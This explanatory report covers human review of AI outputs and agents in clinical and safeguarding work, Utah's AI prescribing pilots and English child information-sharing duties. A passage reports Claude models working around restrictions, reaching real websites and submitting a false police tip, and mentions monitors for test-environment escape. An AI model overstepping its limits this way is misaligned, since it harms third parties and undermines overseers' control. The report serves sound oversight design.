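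Researchers often also blame fluent text when people miss AI errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) states that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test would need to show people the same errors in both polished and clumsy prose.

Omissions leave nothing on the page to question, so readers need to know what the source contained to notice one. The doctors in the study by Taylor and colleagues had been in the room with the patient a few hours earlier, and they answered a survey question specifically about omissions. The nurse in the mother's case had neither advantage.

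People may lose the skill that review requires. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented this among endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. Raka and colleagues distinguish losing a skill ("deskilling") from never acquiring it ("never-skilling"), a risk for trainees who edit AI notes before they have learned to write their own. They also describe "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn the AI's errors as correct practice. Longer breaks, which can relieve tiredness at the end of a shift, will not fix any of these problems.

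### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs a day and 2 per cent contain an error. That makes 8 errors a day. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them leaves 3.2 on average, or 800 over 250 working days. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day on which none gets through is:

(1 − 0.02 × 0.4)^400 ≈ 0.04

That is about one day in 25. Reviewing all 400 outputs at 90 seconds each takes 10 hours, which is more than one person's working day. It would take 4 hours at the 36 seconds that doctors spend on an inbox message. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, and at that rate the review would take 30 hours.

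Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, by changing outputs that were correct. If N is the number of outputs, p the AI's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, the expected number of errors after full review is:

E = N[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f]

A reviewer who wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 392 correct outputs adds 3.9 errors to the 3.2 missed. Ten hours of review therefore reduces the total from 8 errors to 7.1. The table shows the total under other assumptions, always with 400 outputs and f at 1 per cent.

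| Arrangement | Hours of review | AI errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Review everything, catch 60% | 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Review everything, catch 30% | 10 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| Review everything, catch 90% | 10 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| AI error rate of 0.5%, review everything, catch 60% | 10 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Review the riskiest 80 outputs, which contain 80% of errors, catch 60% | 2 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
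| The same 80 outputs with 3 minutes each, catch 85% | 4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

With a catch rate of 30 per cent, roughly what Biro and colleagues found, review leaves more errors than no review. The same is true of full review of the system with a 0.5 per cent error rate, which would have made only 2 errors by itself. Review reduces the total only if f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, is below pd/(1 − p), where p is the system's error rate and d is the catch rate. With a 2 per cent error rate and a 60 per cent catch rate, that limit is about 1.2 per cent. With a 0.5 per cent error rate and the same catch rate, it falls to 0.3 per cent, so reviewers of a more accurate system have to be more careful about what they change.

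Counting all errors equally can mislead. A reviewer who introduces a mistake into a sentence about feeding does much less damage than one who misses a disclosure of abuse, and a care provider could reasonably accept several errors of the first kind to prevent one of the second. Reviewers can also limit the damage by sending a doubtful output for a second opinion instead of rewriting it.

Selective review does well in the table because it saves time and exposes fewer correct outputs to unnecessary changes. It depends on knowing which outputs are risky, and systems differ in how well they support this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's outputs and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability. At 400 outputs a day and 90 seconds per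 review, that difference is about an hour a day.

Errors that the AI does not flag will get through unless people also check unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the US food aid programme. Its central assumptions are that AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and that people correct 80 per cent of the real errors flagged, so 64 per cent of detectable errors are removed. If either figure drops to 60 per cent, this share falls to 48 per cent. In both cases, reviewing only flagged payments brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 24 or 25.

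A care provider can also stop generating outputs that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4 per cent of the AI's drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that never received a reply, which created more drafts to review. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations. The drafts often lacked clinical context, and correcting them could also add to clinicians' work.

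### When a person makes a better system worse

If an AI system is more accurate than its reviewer, and the reviewer cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong, review will tend to lower accuracy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved the diagnoses of 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

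Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), while the doctors who had seen its answers were right in 608 (82.6 per cent). The doctors caught 31 of the system's 92 errors, so d in the formula was 34 per cent. But they also ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the system was right, mostly by keeping their own original mistake, so f was about 10 per cent. For the doctors to improve on the system, f needed to be below 5 per cent.

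In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater benefit. Combinations also tended to do better than either partner when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

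Newer clinical studies have not overturned this. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. It offers distrust as one explanation, since people often override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate than they are, and experts do so most. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it still did no better than the AI alone.

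These results do not justify removing people from clinical or safeguarding work. Most of the experiments used written cases in which someone had already collected the relevant facts. A practitioner may know things the record doesn't contain, such as a patient's manner or a previous visit. The AI's advantage also has to hold for the cases that matter most. If a system summarises messages better than nurses on average but misses brief disclosures that a nurse would notice, a nurse still needs to read those messages.

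### What improves detection

Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's output prevents them from starting with its answer and creates a record of when they changed their minds. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and some still abandoned correct ones. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than it seems.

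Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organisation mixes into the normal work and removes before they can take effect. Adding 12 to a day's 400 outputs would raise the share with an error from 2 per cent to nearly 5. The image-sorting experiments suggest that this would reduce misses but increase false alarms, so the organisation should count both.

Seeding errors also shows how well reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 36 of 60 seeded errors in a week, their catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 48 and 72 per cent. The seeded errors need to resemble real ones, especially omissions, or the estimate will be too high. Raka and colleagues propose a related training method, in which students correct notes with planted errors, starting with obvious ones. Nobody has yet shown that it helps students catch more errors in practice.

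Links to source passages make checking faster, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the system was right on 92.9 per cent of questions when most of the doctors judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent when they judged that none did. The doctors therefore had reason to trust answers that seemed supported. But when the system was wrong, doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the system's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought they saw support. These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign support at random, other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which visual explanations also failed to eliminate the harm from systematically biased recommendations.

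Targeted flags have some of the best experimental support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors who had been trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received both kinds of information together, so it is unclear from the trial how much each contributed.

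A flag can only direct attention to a problem the flagging system detects. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements in hospital summaries, but the title of their companion paper refers to "omission blindness" in AI models that check notes. If a checker passes a summary that leaves out abuse, a nurse could be less likely to open the message. False flags do harm too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts in prescribing software led to an overall increase in prescribing errors. A care provider that uses flags should therefore still have someone check a random sample of unflagged outputs.

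### Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal requirement for human oversight rests on the assumption that people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that this assumption is mostly false. People often cannot judge the quality of an algorithm's output, and when they override it, they frequently do so in the wrong cases.

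Green concludes, as Wilson and colleagues note, that human oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms and shift the blame for their failures. An agency might hesitate to use an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, but feel justified in adopting it if a person makes the final decision. Because that person does not correct the flaws, the policy makes it easier to use a system that the agency should have rejected.

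Experiments since 2022 partly support Green's doubts about reviewers. Reviewers often miss errors and sometimes make results worse, but they usually catch some errors. Doctors in the dermatology study corrected a third of the system's errors, and pathologists did not follow most of the wrong predictions they saw. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, accept that oversight may be humanly impossible in some settings and that poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They treat this as a reason to specify and test oversight, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

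Green's proposal is close to that. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. Before the agent sent any letters in the mother's case, the health service would have had to measure how many omitted disclosures its nurses caught at the speed its rota required.

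## Oversight of actions taken before a person looks

Measuring how many errors a nurse catches is useful only if she sees the output before it takes effect. Some agents act first and leave people to check afterwards. A reviewer who then finds a mistake has to undo it, which is not always possible.

### Overseeing a sequence of actions

A reviewer can check a drafted letter for accuracy, but when an agent files a note, changes a booking and posts the letter, the reviewer has to judge the whole sequence. Roberts and Kowalczyk propose asking whether the agent completed the right workflow, used only permitted actions, followed policy, escalated when it should have, and did all this reliably enough. They add that an agent can reach the right result in a risky way. For example, it might book the correct clinic after opening the records of three other patients with the same surname, which a reviewer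 who checked only the booking would miss.

Actions that are acceptable on their own can also be harmful together. The mother in the invented case had asked to move her appointment, and the health service sends confirmation letters every day. But sending one to a shared home after she had disclosed abuse was dangerous.

Some consequences appear after the agent has finished. Roberts and Kowalczyk describe an agent that collects the documents for a treatment, asks a US insurer to approve it in advance and tracks the request. If nobody reviewed the submission and the insurer refuses a week later, it may be unclear who should deal with the refusal, or whether the care team will hear about it in time to act. Someone therefore has to check the outcome, even when the software marks the task complete.

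### Reliability over many steps

A task of ten independent steps, each 99 per cent reliable, succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. With 20 such steps, the chance of success falls to:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

An agent that did this task for 100 patients a day would leave about 18 of them with at least one failed step.

The steps of a real task often fail for the same reason. If an agent opens the wrong patient's record at the start, everything it does afterwards may be wrong. In a task of 20 steps that each fail 1 per cent of the time, the chance that every step succeeds can be anywhere from 80 per cent, if no task ever contains two failures, to 99 per cent, if all the failures fall in the same tasks. Shared causes therefore make fewer tasks go wrong, but those tasks go wrong throughout. The later steps are also less likely to expose the mistake, because they are consistent with it.

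If an agent corrected half of its failures, each step would effectively be 99.5 per cent reliable, and about 90 per cent of tasks would succeed. But a step that works well in a short test may work less well late in a long task, when the model's context is full of earlier results. A care provider should measure how often whole tasks succeed, because multiplying a vendor's figures for single steps could overestimate or underestimate the success rate.

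### Prior approval, live supervision and later review

Under prior approval, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. This can stop a single harmful letter before anyone receives it, if the reviewer notices the problem.

Utah is letting the company Doctronic test an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. During the first phase, a physician has had to review each renewal before it is issued. In early results reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting the other 9 per cent. If physicians had not reviewed the recommendations, the system would have renewed a prescription without information they considered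 necessary in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests. The figures do not show how many of those renewals would have caused harm, or how many unsafe renewals physicians approved.

Prior approval takes a person's time for every action, including the great majority that are correct. It also delays each action, so a patient who asks for a prescription renewal on Friday night may wait until Monday.

Live supervision means watching an agent while it works, with the power to stop it. It suits faults that build up over several actions, such as cancelling every appointment in a clinic one by one. Because agents act faster than people can follow, software usually has to do most of the watching. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one such monitor in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It checks for a model's attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected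 internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For medical agents, Dinc and Ardic suggest tracking unusual patterns of action and how often clinicians override the system.

A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour would probably have let the mother's letter through, because it resembled every other appointment letter. Live supervision also requires someone on duty to respond to alarms. A false alarm interrupts legitimate work and can leave a task half finished.

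In later review, a person checks all actions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. Patients do not have to wait, and the reviewer can compare many cases and notice patterns, such as every letter from one clinic giving the wrong time. Software can help reviewers search more records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes such a search for cases where models had reached the open internet during security tests.

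Reviewing an action after it has taken effect can only help people repair the harm and stop the same fault from recurring, so it needs to happen quickly. Suppose an agent sends 40 letters a day and a software update makes 1 per cent of them unsafe. If the first weekly review after the update finds the fault, the agent will have sent up to 280 letters, about 3 of them unsafe. If the first review takes place 60 days after the update, the agent will have sent 2,400 letters, about 24 of them unsafe.

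### Which actions people can undo

The choice between these forms of oversight depends partly on whether someone can undo the action and partly on how much harm it does in the meantime.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What may remain | Reasonable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes, by deleting it | Nothing, if nobody has used it | A check before use |
| Move a routine appointment | Usually, if the old slot is still free | A missed visit or wasted journey | Later review |
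| Cancel an urgent appointment | Only if someone notices in time | A delayed diagnosis | Prior approval |
| Add an entry to a record | Staff can correct it | Copies elsewhere, and decisions based on them | Prior approval for entries such as allergies and allegations |
| Issue a prescription | Yes, until the patient takes the medicine | Side effects or an untreated illness | Depends on the medicine and the patient |
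| Disclose sensitive information | No | The recipient's knowledge of it | Prior approval, or a rule that blocks it |

Whether an action is reversible often depends on when someone discovers it. Staff can restore a cancelled cancer appointment within minutes, but if nobody notices the cancellation for three months, the patient cannot get that time back. Some irreversible actions, such as sending a patient the same reminder twice, do little harm.

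An agent can cause harm by failing to act, and the log then contains no action to reverse. To find a missing referral, a reviewer would have to compare the patients who should have been referred with those who were.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office is less willing to let companies run a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. So far, the office has kept controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients out of its prescribing pilots.

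### Utah's acne prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of how it works. An adult living in Utah proves their identity, gives consent, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Physician review becomes lighter as the pilot progresses.

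| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

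To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also requires that the system has not missed any "hard stops", fixed rules that block a case or send it to a person. These cover patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The system can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne that can cause birth defects.

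The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and makes Nolla "fully responsible" for proper monitoring. The company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Patients can ask for a physician at any time.

Each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, but in the second stage the system may issue it up to a week before a physician reviews the case.

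Utah has set stricter numerical tests for Legion, a company whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must approve the first 250 requests before the system acts, and the system must match their decisions more than 98 per cent of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the system has acted, with a threshold of more than 99 per cent, and then review random monthly samples.

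### What 500 cases can reveal

Suppose that the acne pilot recorded no serious failures in 500 independent cases. The true failure rate might still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely can go 500 cases without failing. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate, p, at which a run this clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006

The results would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 1 in 167. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 cases would be:

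0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A failure rate of 1 in 167 might be tolerable if failure meant a slightly irritating cream, but it would be unacceptable if failure meant a fatal overdose. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

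The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they caught only 60 per cent, a clean record over 500 cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. The cases must also resemble those the system will handle later. Five hundred patients with light skin would provide little evidence about how well it assesses acne on dark skin. A software update can make the old results irrelevant. TechTarget reports that the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello fears "scope creep", in which vendors could make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

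The pilot's 95 per cent agreement test is much less demanding than requiring a run without failures. A system that physicians would agree with 90 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. At 93 per cent, the chance is about 29 per cent. The agreement rate also gives trivial and dangerous differences the same weight. In the renewal pilot, Doctronic graded its disagreements by medical risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk".

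Monthly sampling is slow to find rare failures. If a service issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 1,000 was seriously wrong, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a wrong one in any month, so finding the first would take ten months on average. The rule that a physician reviews every reported side effect should shorten that time, but only when the patient notices a problem and reports it.

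Reviewers can also reach a required total while having hardly seen some medicines. Doctronic's agreement originally let the whole system advance after physicians reviewed 250 prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs, according to Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so physicians could have reviewed an average of only 1.3 prescriptions per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance.

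### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one July incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press accounts, including Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

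Anthropic identified the tip in a later review and told the police, but by then they had had the false information for two months. Their spam label may have kept it from misleading an investigation, but a health service cannot count on the recipient of a wrong referral to ignore it. The delay also suggests that keeping logs is not enough, because someone has to search them often and know what to look for.

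These incidents do not show how often a clinical agent would take unintended actions, because they happened in tests and internal work where the models could reach the open web. An agent connected only to a hospital's booking system could not submit a form to the police. In September, Anthropic published a separate assessment of incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It considered that behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The October disclosure is more relevant to clinical work in one respect: a model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to completing its task.

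### Limits set in advance

An instruction such as "do not send letters to shared addresses" makes such letters less likely, but the model may overlook it or work around it. The agent cannot send the letters if its account has no access to the mailing system. Care providers should therefore enforce the most important limits through permissions in ordinary software. Utah similarly requires companies that want to issue new prescriptions to use "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", meaning fixed rules that give the same result every time.

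A closed list specifies what the agent may do and blocks everything else. Utah's renewal pilots each have a published list of about 20 to 200 medicines. Dinc and Ardic report that many medical agents already work within predefined areas of action and need explicit human approval for high-impact actions.

A permitted action can still be wrong for a particular patient. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) describes a system that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends fluids and an antibiotic. This treatment could kill a patient with kidney failure if the system has no record of the condition. The list of permitted actions therefore needs to include conditions for taking them. For example, software could block an order for fluids unless the record contains a recent kidney test.

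Required escalation means the agent must hand certain cases to a person. Legion's system must do so if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. Physicians judged 31 per cent of Doctronic's escalations overcautious, which is about 9 of every 100 requests. The state called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Otherwise, a vendor that advertises savings in staff time would have a reason to loosen the triggers.

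A waiting period delays an irreversible action so that someone can cancel it. A health service might hold every letter until the end of the next working day and show it to the practitioner who knows the family. The delay protects people only if somebody looks at the letters before they go out. Most appointment letters could wait that long without causing problems, but the service would need another route for urgent referrals, because waiting could harm the patient.

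A named person must also be able to halt the system without asking a manager or the vendor. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a plan for half-finished tasks. The care provider can decide in advance which events require a halt, such as one letter sent to an unsafe address, so nobody has to argue about it while the agent is still running. Utah's automatic return to full physician review works this way.

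People can configure limits wrongly. In its September incidents, Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. Outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system also found potential weaknesses. Before launch, a care provider should ask testers to try to make the agent do each thing it should be unable to do, and repeat the tests after every update.

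### Using AI agents to check other agents

Software can review far more actions than people can. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, designed a team of AI agents modelled on how a nurse refers a difficult case to a physician, who may refer it to a specialist. One agent reads the case and recruits reviewers with suitable roles. Another assigns the reviewers to up to three tiers, and simpler cases start at the lowest tier. Each reviewer records a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and whether it recommends escalating the case.

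If i stands for a reviewer and t for a tier, the basic rule for moving a case up is:

η(i,t) = 1 for at least one reviewer i, or η(consensus,t) = 1

Here η is 1 when the reviewer, or the tier as a group, recommends escalation, and 0 otherwise. One reviewer's recommendation can therefore trigger escalation even if the others disagree. The next tier may accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent combines the opinions into one assessment. The system can also call in a human clinician, and tended to do so both when its agents were confident that a case was dangerous and when they were unsure.

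The system beat the strongest alternatives on four of five healthcare safety tests. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the language models Kim and colleagues used, it scored 62.0 per cent on medical triage, compared with 57.1 per cent for the next best method. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, presumably because a danger dismissed there may never reach the specialists. Putting stronger models in the early tiers helped. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent.

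These results come from written test cases, so they do not show how well the system would stop a live agent from sending a letter. A triage score of 62 per cent is too low for unsupervised use, although newer models may do better. The system also chooses its team at the start and cannot add another specialist if the discussion reveals a problem that nobody on the team understands.

Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three AI reviewers each missed 20 per cent of dangers independently, all three would miss the same danger 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all three read a summary that left out a mother's disclosure, all three would miss it. Reviewers built on the same language model may also make the same mistakes. A care provider that uses AI reviewers should give them the original message and measure how often they fail on the same cases.

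### Whether well-tested systems should act alone

The main argument for letting AI systems act alone is that waiting for a person can also cause harm. Mello accepts that many patients face physical or financial barriers to seeing a physician about a renewal, and expects shortages of rural clinicians to make this worse. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood pressure medicine. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that automated renewal could help people with chronic diseases keep taking their medicines. The case for requiring prior approval is also weaker when reviewers miss most errors or worsen the results of a system that is more accurate than they are.

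Physicians' organisations have opposed Utah's renewal pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board asked the state to suspend the pilot because a renewal can require a clinician to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staged design itself because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous".

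The board's objection is persuasive for a patient whose condition has changed, but less so for someone who has taken the same dose safely for years. The system therefore needs to tell these patients apart. Physicians wanted more information for 9 per cent of recommended renewals, which is reason to doubt that it yet does so well enough. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence that patients were better off.

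Another objection, raised in an article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, is that independent prescribing has until now required years of education, supervised training, examinations and a licence. The article accepts that renewals carry less risk than diagnosis or surgery. Supporters could reply that a staged pilot resembles medical training, in which doctors work under close supervision before they practise alone. The comparison holds only in part, because a pilot provides evidence only about cases like those in it, while a doctor's training also covers situations that no examiner tested.

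The argument for independent action is strongest when the task is narrow, errors come to light quickly and someone can reverse them before they do much harm. Prescriptions for acne creams come closer to meeting these conditions than most others. In the mother's case, moving an appointment meets them, unlike posting a letter to a shared home. The health service could let the agent rebook routine visits on its own and require a person to read the original message before any letter goes out. Exempting messages that are only about appointments would leave the agent to decide which messages qualify, and it had already treated the mother's message as only about an appointment.

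## Decisions about safeguarding information

A rule that lets an AI agent handle some parents' messages alone depends on a judgement about how likely those messages are to mention abuse. When a safeguarding judgement like this is uncertain, there is often no cautious option, because a family can come to serious harm whether a service shares information or withholds it. Much clinical work does have a cautious option, such as repeating a test.

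### Why safeguarding is a hard case

The Department for Education's *Statutory guidance for the information sharing duty* (2026) describes poor information sharing as a long-standing factor in serious child safeguarding incidents. Sharing can also put a child in danger. The department's *Information Sharing Duty* (2026), draft guidance for safeguarding organisations, gives the example of a 12-year-old in hiding from a parent after concerns about domestic abuse. Colleagues ask a practitioner to upload the case details, including the child's whereabouts, to a system that many agencies can open. The practitioner uploads everything except the location and contact arrangements, shares those only with the few people who need them, and records what they withheld and why. An AI agent instructed to complete the shared record might have filled in the address.

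The evidence is usually partial. In another of the draft's examples, police investigating a drug network learn that two 17-year-olds linked to it know a 14-year-old at their school who has gone missing several times. Nothing shows directly that anyone has exploited the younger child. The police still tell the school and children's services, because each agency may hold a fact that means little until someone combines it with the others. An AI tool that assessed each document separately might find nothing worrying in any of them.

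People also dispute the evidence, so the record needs to show who said what. If a mother reports violence and her partner denies it, a summary that presents her allegation as fact is unfair to him, and one that softens it to "relationship difficulties" may endanger her.

Someone with access to the record may be the source of the danger. In the invented case, a correct summary in the baby's record would have fixed the omission but created another risk. If the mother's partner has parental responsibility, he can usually ask to see the record, and he may already have online access. The health service can withhold information likely to cause serious harm, but only if someone has recognised the danger and restricted the entry.

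Finally, a social worker who closes a case may never learn whether the abuse continued, whereas a hospital can compare a suspected fracture with a later scan. A baby cannot describe the abuse, and a frightened adult may withdraw what they said. Abuse that everyone missed looks the same in the records as no abuse. If staff investigate only the cases an AI system flags, every abused child they find will be one it flagged, so the system will appear to miss nobody.

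### The English rules on confidentiality and sharing

Under English common law, a practitioner can disclose confidential information if the person consents, the law requires disclosure or there is an overriding public interest. These rules still govern much of the confidential information about adults. For children, Parliament has added a duty to share information, which took effect on 30 September 2026.

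The *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* places a duty to share information on councils, NHS bodies, the police, schools and others, including organisations that provide services for them. The duty applies when one of these organisations holds information about a child, or about another person that relates to the child, and considers it relevant to safeguarding the child or promoting the child's welfare. The organisation must then disclose the information to another organisation covered by the duty, so far as it considers that this may help the recipient's safeguarding or welfare work. It need not do so if it considers that disclosing the information would be more detrimental to the child than withholding it.

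A disclosure under the duty does not breach confidentiality, so it needs neither consent nor a separate judgement about the public interest. The concern also does not have to be serious enough to justify a child protection investigation. Data protection law still applies. The Department for Education draft advises organisations to share only what is necessary, and to consider sending an extract or summary if the recipient does not need the whole file. If an AI tool writes that summary, the recipient will not receive anything it leaves out.

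The exception is narrow. Under the draft, a parent's objection, a lack of consent or a practitioner's unease does not meet it by itself. Safeguarding Network's *New Information Sharing Duty*, an account of the final guidance for schools, reports that the guidance also describes the exception as rare. It also calls asking for consent a "false choice", because the organisation would have to share the information anyway. Asking a suspected abuser for consent could also warn them. Practitioners should normally tell families what they have shared, but the draft recognises that openness can lead to harm or intimidation.

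Directors of children's services found the draft's explanation of confidentiality "broadly helpful" but asked for more clarity on other points, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Directors of Children's Services urge greater clarity in information sharing duty*.

The mother's message about violence against her also related to her baby. Under the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, a child who sees, hears or experiences the effects of domestic abuse is also a victim if the child is related to either adult. The health service would therefore probably have had to share the disclosure with children's services, whether or not she agreed. It should also have told her it was doing so, if it could do that safely. The duty to share covers organisations, not her partner, so it gave the service no reason to send anything to the home.

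The Act's duty depends on what an organisation "considers" relevant, which creates a difficulty for services that use AI to read messages. The agent removed the disclosure before the nurse could consider it, so the service might argue that the duty never arose. The mother could reply that the service held her message and chose a system that kept part of it from its staff. The duty is only about two months old, so neither side could cite much case law.

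A second duty, to report child sexual abuse, will raise the same problem. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, people who work or volunteer in regulated activity with children in England will have to report abuse to the police or the council if they witness it or if a child or perpetrator tells them about it. The law received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to NSPCC Learning's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026). The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in *Offences against Children* (2026) that the duty would start at least 12 months after that.

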